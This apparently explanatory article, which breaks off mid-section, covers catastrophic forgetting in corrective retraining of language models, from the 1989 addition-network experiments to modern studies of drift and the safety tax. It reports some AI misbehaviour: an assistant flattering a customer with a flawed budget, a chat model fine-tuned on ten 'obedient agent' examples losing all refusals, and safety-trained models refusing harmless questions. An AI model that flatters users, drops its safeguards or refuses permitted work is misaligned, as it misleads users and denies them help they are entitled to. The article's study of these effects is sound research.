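# Catastrophic forgetting and the stability–plasticity trade-off in corrective retraining

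## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why does it matter for correcting a deployed model?

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new causes it to lose a large part of its earlier abilities. Psychologists demonstrated it in the late 1980s in small networks that learned to add, and it remains a concern for the far larger networks behind today's language models. It matters for AI governance because developers who find a fault in a deployed model will often want to train the fault away. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of industrial practice, describes companies that must keep updating their deployed models rather than train each version from scratch. If the training that removes a fault also removes useful skills, developers have a reason to delay corrections.

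Suppose a firm that sells accounting software offers its customers an AI assistant. A customer who wants to open a second shop pastes in a budget that leaves out the rent and asks for an opinion. The assistant calls the plan impressive and wishes the customer luck. When another customer asks it to check the same budget line by line, it immediately finds the missing rent.

The assistant has the *capability* to spot the error, meaning it can do so when it tries. It also has a *disposition* to flatter, meaning it tends to do so across situations. The firm is the assistant's *principal*, the person or organization that directs an AI model and may change it. A developer or a state can also be a principal. The firm wants *corrective retraining*, which is further training of the existing model that changes the disposition and keeps the capabilities. After retraining, the assistant should mention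 the rent unasked and remain as good as it was at everything else.

### How training works

A neural network is a large formula that turns one set of numbers into another. Its adjustable numbers, called *weights*, determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the units after it. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. It reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

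Training needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. At 0.6 the loss is 0.511, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

*Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

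new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With a *learning rate* of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight moves to 2 and the loss falls to 1. With a learning rate of 1.1, the weight overshoots to 5.4 and the loss rises to 5.76. Training a real network repeats this step many thousands of times, updating all the weights together. The gradient comes only from the examples in the current batch, so nothing in the update rule protects skills those examples don't exercise.

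The learning rate therefore affects how much a model forgets as well as how fast it learns. In one experiment from *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), small transformers (the type of network that underlies language models) first learned to work out answers from information in the prompt, then had a second round of training that rewarded storing new knowledge in the weights. With larger learning rates, they learned the new knowledge quickly but got worse at the earlier skill. The researchers avoided this damage in their main experiment by replacing 10% of the second-round examples with fresh material from the first round, a method called replay.

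Developers train a language model in stages. *Pretraining* runs gradient descent on a huge body of general text and gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. *Post-training* is all later training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

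Post-training uses two main kinds of signal. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects prompts and the replies it wants, then trains the model to reproduce those replies, using the same next-token loss as before. The accounting firm might write a few thousand conversations in which the assistant politely raises the missing rent. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces several replies, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Nobody has to write the ideal reply, but the firm would have to supply a grader that marks down unearned praise.

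### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989 two psychologists, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, published a test of whether neural networks could serve as models of human memory. Their network was tiny by today's standards, with 28 input units, 50 hidden units, 24 output units and roughly 2,600 connections. The input units encoded two digits and an arithmetic operation, and the output units encoded the answer. When trained on all the addition problems in random order, the network learned them all.

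McCloskey and Cohen then taught the sums in sequence, as they supposed a school would. The network first practiced the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it made no mistakes, and then moved on to the 17 "twos" facts. Children can still add one after they learn to add two, but the network quickly lost the ones. Its score on them dropped from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos, and to 30% after two passes. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, reports that the score fell to 20% within the first five trials, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth.

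Some interference between old and new learning was expected, because human memory shows it too. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learned to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. They forgot the first list gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task forgot its first list abruptly. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in these networks, but McCloskey and Cohen noted that some descriptions made the problem sound mild or easy to avoid, and suggested that this might be why it had received little attention.

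Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar conclusion using networks that were trained on items one after another and later tested on recognizing them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, they also often became worse at telling studied items from items they had never seen. None of the variants Ratcliff tried, including one that began with some memory already in place, fixed these problems.

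Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the addition network and confirmed the collapse, but they doubted that the knowledge was gone. With 16 problems in each set and no overlap between the sets, the average number of correct ones problems fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. After 40 passes through the twos, they trained the network on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, and over the first 25 passes the network made fewer errors on the ones than on the equally difficult threes. This faster relearning, which psychologists call *savings*, showed that some trace of the old skill had survived in the weights.

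Hetherington and Seidenberg also argued that no school teaches arithmetic in separate blocks, since practice sheets mix new problems with old ones. So they phased in each new set of problems while phasing out the earlier sets. The network still answered 91% of the ones problems correctly 35 passes after it last practiced them, and after 2,730 trials on other problems.

Both sides of this early exchange were right, within limits. Training in strict blocks produces the collapse, and a modest amount of mixed practice largely prevents it, at least in a network of this size. The savings result is less general than it first seemed. French notes that later work found cases in which forgetting was more severe and relearning was slow. Hetherington and Seidenberg warned against drawing general principles from toy problems, including their own.

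Corrective retraining can easily create the conditions for catastrophic forgetting. If a firm collects a few thousand examples of candid replies and trains its assistant on those alone, the training includes none of the earlier material that would help the assistant keep its other abilities. A trace of the old flattery may also survive in the weights, as a trace of the forgotten sums did, and could make the flattery quicker to relearn.

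### The stability–plasticity dilemma

Stephen Grossberg, who studies mathematical models of the brain, had named the general problem before these experiments. In 1980 he called it the *stability–plasticity dilemma*, the question of how a brain can learn quickly without wiping out what it already knows. *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness* (Grossberg, 1999) gives the everyday example that people meet new friends without fearing that learning a new face will make them forget their parents' faces.

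*Plasticity* is a system's ability to learn new things, and *stability* is its ability to retain what it has learned. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, argue that a single memory system cannot provide both. Either it is rigid and cannot form new categories, or it is unstable and keeps recoding the ones it has. They add a second subsystem that detects unfamiliar input and triggers a search for a new category, so that the input does not overwrite an old one. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent have no such detector. They use the same weights for old and new skills, and French attributes both their ability to generalize well and their forgetting to this sharing.

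It is easy to get perfect stability by leaving the weights alone, or perfect plasticity by optimizing only for the new examples. The accounting firm needs a point in between, which it can look for by adjusting the learning rate, the number of training steps, the mixture of data, and which weights may change.

Stability is not always desirable, though. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, points out that the brain should forget the motor settings that once controlled an infant's body, because they would be useless for moving an adult's. Grossberg considers catastrophic forgetting a good property for that kind of learning. A principal who wants to remove a bad disposition from a model similarly wants the model to forget that disposition, but to retain nearly everything else it does.

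### Measuring how far a model has moved

Test scores are one way to see what retraining has done. A finer instrument is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If *P* is the old model's distribution over possible answers and *Q* the new model's, the divergence is the sum, over all answers *x*, of

*P*(*x*) × ln( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) )

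Suppose a customer asks whether shop rent counts as a business expense. Before retraining, the assistant answered "yes", correctly, with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. After retraining, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or 0.226 *nats*, the unit used with the natural logarithm. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order of the two models matters, and measuring the same change from the new model to the old one gives 0.311 nats.

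"Yes" is still the more probable answer, so a test that checks only the model's top choice would show no loss. Customers would notice, though, because an assistant that samples its answers from these probabilities would now be wrong four times in ten instead of one time in ten. In practice, researchers compute the divergence for each token and average it over many texts.

The figure measures how much the assistant's behavior changed, not whether the change was an improvement. The firm hopes for a large divergence on requests for an opinion about a weak business plan, and one close to zero on questions about rent and tax.

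### What sets a correction apart

Most research on forgetting belongs to a field called *continual learning*, and most of that field has a simpler aim than the firm does. Jiang and colleagues define continual learning as the study of how a model can acquire new knowledge from a sequence of tasks while preserving the capabilities it already has. Under this aim, everything the model has already learned is worth keeping.

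To correct a model, the principal starts with two lists, a *change list* of behavior to remove and a *keep list* of behavior to preserve. For the accounting firm, the change list contains praise for unsound plans and, probably, agreement with customers who are mistaken about the tax rules. The keep list contains arithmetic, bookkeeping, clear writing and the languages in which customers write. It also contains dispositions, such as being courteous, refusing to help with fraud and praising plans that deserve it.

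Continual learning methods therefore need care when a principal uses them to correct a model. One family trains the new model to stay close to the old model's outputs. Applied to every prompt, this preserves the flattery along with the bookkeeping. Mixing in old conversations does the same if the assistant flatters customers in them. To protect only the keep list, somebody has to decide which list each kind of prompt belongs to, and some cases are hard to place. Encouragement for a nervous customer with a sound plan belongs on the keep list, but it can look very much like the flattery the firm is trying to remove.

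A correction can fail on either list. The assistant may keep flattering users, or it may stop but lose some of its bookkeeping skill. The training may also overcorrect, making the assistant cold and critical of good budgets, and so damage behavior on the keep list. A firm that tested only for flattery would count the last two outcomes as successes.

The keep list is also harder to write than the change list. Customer complaints will supply most of the change list, but the keep list includes every skill that some customer relies on, including many that nobody at the firm has thought to test. If retraining damages one of these untested skills, the firm will probably learn of it from the customer.

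## Why does training on new behavior damage old skills?

Old and new skills share weights, so training on new examples alone can damage the old skills. A model with only two weights can illustrate how this happens, even when it has room for both skills.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its old task has a single example, the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2. Starting from weights of zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1, where the prediction is correct.

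The new task also has a single example, with input (1, 0) and target 3. The model currently answers 1, so its error (the answer minus the target) is −2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input, which gives −2 for *w*₁ and 0 for *w*₂. Training therefore raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

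The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, since the new answer is 3 and the old one is 3 − 1 = 2. A network can also forget because it is too small to hold everything, but this one forgot because the new example has a zero in second place, so training on it could not change *w*₂. Training on the old example again, alongside the new one, corrects *w*₂. At (3, 1) the old answer is 2 too high, so the old example pushes both weights down while the new example pushes *w*₁ back up, until they settle at (3, −1).

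### Gradient interference

The same thing happens in a large network. A small training step on a new example changes the loss on an old one by approximately

−learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step improves both tasks. If it is zero, the old task is unaffected. If it is negative, learning the new task damages the old one, which researchers call *gradient interference*. In the two-weight model, one step on the new task with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (1.2, 1). The old gradient is then (0.2, 0.2) and the new one (−1.8, 0), so the sum is −0.36. The old task now calls for a smaller *w*₁ and the new task for a larger one.

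It is even possible to calculate the final damage before training starts. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derive a formula that, for one old and one new example, reduces to

change in old answer = −(overlap of old and new ÷ overlap of new with itself) × error on the new task

The overlap of two examples is the dot product of the gradients of their answers. In the two-weight model those gradients are the inputs, so both overlaps equal 1, and the formula gives −1 × (−2) = +2, which matches the observed change from 2 to 4. The formula is exact when the answer is a linear function of the weights being trained, and approximate when training changes a whole network. In tests on small image classifiers, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, and one to six directions of change, shared by many old answers, accounted for 50% to 90%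 of the forgetting.

### Does it help if the tasks are similar?

In linear models with more weights than they need, worst-case forgetting is greatest when the old and new tasks are moderately similar. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that when such a model learns two tasks once each, the worst-case forgetting is proportional to cos²θ × (1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the inputs of the two tasks. The product is 0 at 0° and 90°, about 0.03 at 10° and 80°, and peaks at 0.25 at 45°. Inputs that point the same way teach the model the same thing, and inputs at right angles do not affect each other. At angles in between, a training step changes the old answer without making it correct. The two-weight example is a worst case in this sense, because the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 45°.

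Experiments with neural networks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) also found the most forgetting when tasks were moderately similar. But the pattern depends on how many spare weights the model has. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues showed this in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) for a linear model whose second task is a partly rotated copy of the first. With no spare weights, worst-case forgetting rises steadily as the rotation affects more dimensions, reaching 1 (on a normalized scale) at half of them and 2 at all of them. With a huge surplus, it is much lower but still peaks at 0.0625 when half are affected.

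Newer experiments fit the second pattern better. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network forgot more of its first task when a later task shared fewer classes with it. The linear theory also assumes that the network's internal features stay nearly fixed during training. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues found in *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) that forgetting in image classifiers rose sharply once training changed those features beyond a certain degree. Past that point, making the network wider no longer helped, and learning new features helped only when the tasks were very similar.

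The theory is also limited for corrective retraining because Evron and colleagues assume that some set of weights solves both tasks. A correction deliberately breaks this assumption, since the accounting firm wants a different answer to the same unsound budget. The theory does apply to the keep list, where old and new behavior should be compatible. It suggests that the skills most at risk may be those that partly overlap with the correction, such as encouraging a customer whose plan is sound.

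### Is the old skill erased or only out of reach?

The weights (3, 1) contain no trace of the old answer, 2. Larger networks often keep more information about what they learned before. Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network relearned its lost sums unusually fast, and later researchers have recovered lost skills in several other ways.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. Deleting a few weights or neurons, or briefly training the model on the original kind of data again, restored the original ability. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters an underlying capability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of it.

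Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning can disrupt this inference. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kotha and colleagues recovered lost capabilities just by changing the prompt.

The clearest test of whether forgotten facts are still stored comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model to memorize biographies of 100,000 invented people and answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred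 from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken during those first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies taken at the end of the new training still scored 96%.

A model can regain a disposition as easily as it lost it. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refused every harmful request in their test, on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its refusal rate fell to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. A developer that accidentally weakens its assistant's refusals may therefore be able to repair them with little training, but flattery that it has trained away might return just as easily.

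Some lost skills return without retraining on the old examples. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights on a series of unrelated tasks. After the second task, one model's score on counting objects had dropped to 67% of its original level. After two more tasks, it had risen to 122%. They attribute most forgetting in these models to the prompt activating the wrong internal function, while the right one remains intact.

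Palit and colleagues explain how such a recovery can happen. They trained a small transformer on new facts whose answers all came from one half of the possible answers. Recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. At first, training shifted the internal representations of all the facts in one shared direction, toward the new answers, which hid the old facts but left the differences between them intact. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, this shared shift became counterproductive, and training reversed it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact kept accumulating and caused the slow decline.

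The shared push also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning it on new facts, Palit and colleagues subtracted the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size did nothing. But continued training reversed the collapse only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. When the model learned which companies make certain real products, its recall of the old facts kept declining, because the kind of product hints at the kind of company, which kept the shared push useful. Corrections usually teach a pattern, such as candor, so lost skills may not return by themselves. This inference goes beyond the experiment, which covered only facts in one pretrained model.

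### Words that the new data rarely uses

Some forgetting begins in the last layer of a language model, which holds a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies that token's row by its internal representation of the text so far. It then converts the scores into probabilities. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the rows of tokens that seldom or never occur in the new data.

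Whenever such a token doesn't appear, training lowers its score slightly. The gradient is tiny because the model already gave the token a low probability, but it always pushes the score down. The effect would be small in plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses a variant such as *Adam*, which divides the running average of each weight's gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, ε. This gives weights with small, steady gradients nearly the same step as weights with large ones. For a weight whose gradient is steadily 0.00000005, the usual ε of 0.00000001 gives a step of about 83% of the learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 cuts the step to about 0.05%.

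Training on new behavior sends a constant signal to change the weights that should stay the same, and the new data contains nothing to oppose it. This differs from the two-weight model, where the problem was that a weight that needed to change received no signal.

To find where the forgetting came from, Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on Korean text while freezing one group of weights at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on other text, such as English and code. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the rest of the network prevented at most 2.7%.

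Raising ε to 0.0001 for the output layer alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight models, which ranged from 160 million to 12 billion weights. The models learned Korean about as well as before. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Chinese model, the rise in loss on old text shrank from 0.629 to 0.202 nats. The smallest model collapsed at its best learning rate, and the setting helped it only at lower rates. In two of six runs, another model benefited little and learned less Korean.

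The change has to be made before training. Editing the drifted rows afterward recovered less than 5% of the loss, because other changes to the same rows had already partly compensated for the drift. Palit and colleagues had much more success editing after training, but they edited the network's inner layers and measured recall of individual facts. Whether a later edit can restore a skill may depend on where in the network the damage is.

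Raising ε helps less when the correction uses familiar language. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned on English instructions, which introduce little new vocabulary, raising ε in the output layer removed only 5.6% to 14.6% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 27.9% to 44.8%, but reduced new learning by up to 15.4%. The accounting firm's candid replies would use much the same English as its older training material, so it would probably face this harder case.

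### The output layer and the layers below it

Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, 2026) measured how much of the damage lies in the output layer and how much lies deeper. After training models on a series of classification tasks, such as recognizing a customer's intent, they tested each model as it stood, tested it again with a new classifier fitted to its internal representations, and measured how well those representations separated the categories without any classifier. As they stood, the models appeared to have forgotten nearly everything. Fitting a new classifier recovered almost all of the lost performance, and the third measure showed moderate damage to the representations.

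Kim and colleagues next retrained only the output layer, keeping the rest of the model frozen. For models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy from 11% to 75%, against 96% for models that had learned all the tasks together. For three methods that replay old material or imitate the old model's outputs, it closed 96% to 99% of the gap. These figures measure how much accuracy is recoverable, not what a deployed model would score, because the procedure could retune the output layer for each task before testing it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the remaining loss was close to zero on one dataset for identifying relations between people, places and organizations, but about 44 points on another.

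Stability and plasticity also conflict most consistently in the deeper layers. Kim and colleagues correlated how well each method preserved old categories with how much it improved on new ones. In the deeper layers, the correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measure. For the full model, the correlation was weak and its sign varied between models. Both quantities include the score immediately after learning a task, which makes some negative correlation inevitable, so the consistency is stronger evidence than the sign. A method can therefore appear to avoid the trade-off because it protects the output layer, while the layers beneath it learn little that is new.

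## How much capability do language models lose when they are retrained?

A model can lose many correct answers without its average test score changing. Suppose the accounting firm asks its assistant the same 100 questions before and after a correction, and the assistant gets 70 right both times. It may have lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 others, which don't help a customer who relied on one of the lost ones.

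### Counting losses question by question

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, avoided this problem by comparing models one question at a time. They tested nearly 30 models before and after some stage of further training, using about 100 sets of questions. A question counts as *forgetting* if the model answered it correctly before the further training and wrongly afterward, and as *backward transfer*, or gain, if the model answered it wrongly before and correctly afterward.

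Lucky guesses distort the count, because most of the tests are multiple-choice. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With four options, three guesses in four are wrong, so the assistant's 30 wrong answers imply that it guessed 40 times, got 10 of those right by luck, and knew the other 60 answers. Some of the 10 lucky answers would turn into errors on a second test even if training had changed nothing. The researchers estimate how many by multiplying the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers afterward, which gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. They would subtract 3 from the 10 lost questions and report 7, and correct the gains in the same way.

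This correction is mild. An unchanged assistant that guessed again on the same 40 questions would lose 7 or 8 correct answers rather than 3, because about three-quarters of its lucky answers would be wrong the second time. The researchers also made a stricter count, using only questions on which repeated runs agreed, and the results were close to those of the first count. Their comparisons between models and subjects are therefore more reliable than the exact levels, which may still include some luck.

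### Losses at each stage of training

The table shows results for seven of the models, as percentages of all questions after correcting for luck. A *base model* has had only pretraining. *Instruction tuning* turns it into an assistant, and *reasoning training* teaches a model to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. The B in a model's name stands for billions of weights.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
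|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Light reasoning training of an assistant | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Heavy reasoning training of an assistant, on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

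Llama 3.1 8B's average score barely changed during instruction tuning, even though more than a fifth of its answers switched between right and wrong. In mathematics, 19.3% of its answers went from wrong to right and 7.3% went from right to wrong. In a category labeled culture, 25.3% went from right to wrong and 3.9% went from wrong to right, although that category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about movie recommendations.

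Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain from instruction tuning to the model's existing knowledge becoming easier to access. An assistant can show what it knows without the carefully built prompt that a base model often needs. Some of the measured losses are also problems of access. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the right answer inside a Python program, where the scoring software missed it. Using a second language model to read the replies reduced the most extreme losses but left the overall trends the same.

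Models trained on small sets of reasoning examples forgot little, losing the ability to answer between 2.6% and 7.7% of the questions. With large datasets, the amount of data no longer predicted the loss, and its breadth mattered more. Models trained only on mathematics or code lost the most, mainly in distant subjects such as the liberal arts, while models trained on a mixture lost less and gained more. Larger models tended to forget less than smaller ones of the same family.

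The researchers also tried *merging*, which averages the weights of the old and new models to try to combine their strengths. This gave a small improvement only for a model whose training had moved its weights by 1.8% of their original size. When training had moved the weights by about 20%, the merged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer, and at 87% it was worse than both the old and new models.

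### Drift that knowledge tests miss

A principal may want to preserve more than a model's accuracy. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic drift from the original model that harms its capabilities, default behavior or reliability in following instructions. They retrained seven assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material, as a company might adapt a model it had not built.

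The evaluation has three parts. The first measures what a model can do when prompted well, such as solving math problems or answering in several languages. The second measures what it does by default, such as how much it writes and which requests it refuses. The third measures execution, including following a required format, using software tools and staying consistent over a conversation. The suite contains about 19,300 items from 28 existing benchmarks, and each result is a percentage change from the original model.

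A Qwen model with 80 billion weights shows why the extra measures are useful. After legal training, it scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A firm that ran only the first two tests would have missed this loss, which might have affected its Spanish-speaking customers.

Thede and colleagues compared two forms of training. In instruction tuning, the model learned to reproduce the replies in 60,000 examples. In *direct preference optimization*, the developer supplies pairs of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. Average scores fell by 12.66% after instruction tuning and by 2.43% after preference optimization. The two methods had used different data, so the researchers repeated the preference training under matched conditions,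 and scores fell by 2.71%.

The difference in training signal is a likely explanation. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate somebody else's reply word for word, including its length, layout and language. Preference optimization only has to make the model favor one reply over another, and its loss compares the new model's probabilities with the original model's, which discourages large changes. The changes in style fit this account. After instruction tuning on legal data, replies from the Gemma models were 39.3% less wordy and those from the Llama models 35.8% less, and their lengths became more uniform. The Gemma models' score for attempting requests that left out some information fell further, by 54.9%, because they increasingly refused.

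Some of this drift may be harmless. Many customers would welcome shorter replies, but CapTrack's average counts lost wordiness as forgetting, just like lost reasoning. The average therefore measures how far a model moved in directions that might matter, and a principal would have to sort the changes with its own keep list. Preference optimization also caused unwanted changes, making the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests.

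The evidence is mixed on whether larger models lose less and whether broad training data helps. Thede and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, while Harmon and colleagues found a modest one, perhaps because the latter mostly tested knowledge and reasoning. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with general training data, the models retained some abilities better, such as covering all the relevant points in a reply, but lost more of others, such as mathematics. However, half of the legal mixture was already general material, so this test compared broad data with broader data. The models that lost most in the question-by-question count had trained only on code or only on mathematics.

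Two other remedies reduced the drift but lost some of the new legal skill. One merged the retrained model with the original, and the other trained only a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights). No remedy helped across all the capabilities without losing some of what the training was meant to teach.

### The safety tax

Legal and medical training add knowledge, whereas corrective retraining changes how a model tends to behave. The resulting loss of capability has been measured best in models trained to refuse harmful requests, where it is called the *safety tax*. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trace the idea to image classifiers, which became less accurate on ordinary pictures when researchers trained them to withstand deliberately distorted ones. Their definition treats the loss as inevitable.

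*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured capability loss in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its main subject was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by giving reasoning training to an assistant from the Qwen family. The reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful test questions from 16.7% to 60.4%, so the corrective retraining was partly a repair of earlier forgetting.

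The researchers fine-tuned copies of s1.1-32B, each on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions. In the first set, the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", came before every refusal. In the second, each refusal followed a long passage of reasoning, different for each question, about why the request was harmful. The table compares the models' accuracy on three tests: AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (a wider range of mathematics). All figures are percentages.

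| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| After fixed refusals | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

Retraining on fixed refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased all the accuracy gained from reasoning training and left the model less accurate than the assistant it had started from. Reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but they removed only about half of the harmful answers. The average accuracy is somewhat unstable because AIME has only 30 problems, so each one moves the average by more than a point. But fixed refusals also nearly halved the score on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

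Two other reasoning models built on the same assistant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO, followed a similar pattern. Fixed refusals cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% in the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% in LIMO, and each lost about 15 points on GPQA. With reasoned refusals, the DeepSeek model lost just one point on GPQA, but its harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the reasoned refusals, written by a related DeepSeek model, already resembled its own reasoning.

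### Why fixed refusals do so much damage

The most likely explanation is that the 1,000 examples include no math problems with long solutions. Each example pairs a harmful question with the same one-sentence thought, and the model went through the set five times, so it practiced that sentence 5,000 times. The easiest way to lower the loss is to make the sentence a likely opening for any thought, and no example produces a gradient that pushes the other way. A model that has learned to stop thinking after one line cannot work through a competition problem, even if it still has the mathematical knowledge it needs.

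Huang and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, but later work with a smaller model from the same family supports it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, gave s1.1-7B harmless questions that sound dangerous. Before safety training, it answered all of them. After training on the fixed refusals to harmful questions, it answered only about half, and its replies relied heavily on the stock sentence it had learned.

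The same researchers varied the number of examples. The model's reasoning accuracy was 56.6% with 100 fixed refusals and 16.4% with 600. Ten examples raised its average score on three safety tests from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for the full 1,000. This resembles the result of Zheng and colleagues, who restored a chat model's refusals with ten examples, and suggests that most of the later examples added little safety but did considerable further damage. However, even ten examples made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless questions.

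Training on a small dataset does not by itself cause large losses. The reasoning training that produced s1.1-32B also used about 1,000 examples, and in the question-by-question count that model lost only 3.9% of its old answers. The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number. The training settings may matter too. Huang and colleagues updated all the weights at a single learning rate, 0.00005, and did not try reinforcement learning, so their figures describe one simple correction method. A lower learning rate might have reduced the loss.

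### Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that models lose capability in safety training because they are taught with text they would never have written. Safety examples usually come from a stronger model or from human writers, and training on them moves the model toward an unfamiliar way of thinking on every subject. So before training, the researchers had the model rewrite each thought and refusal in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task itself, they used the original text instead. They then trained the model on these examples in the ordinary way.

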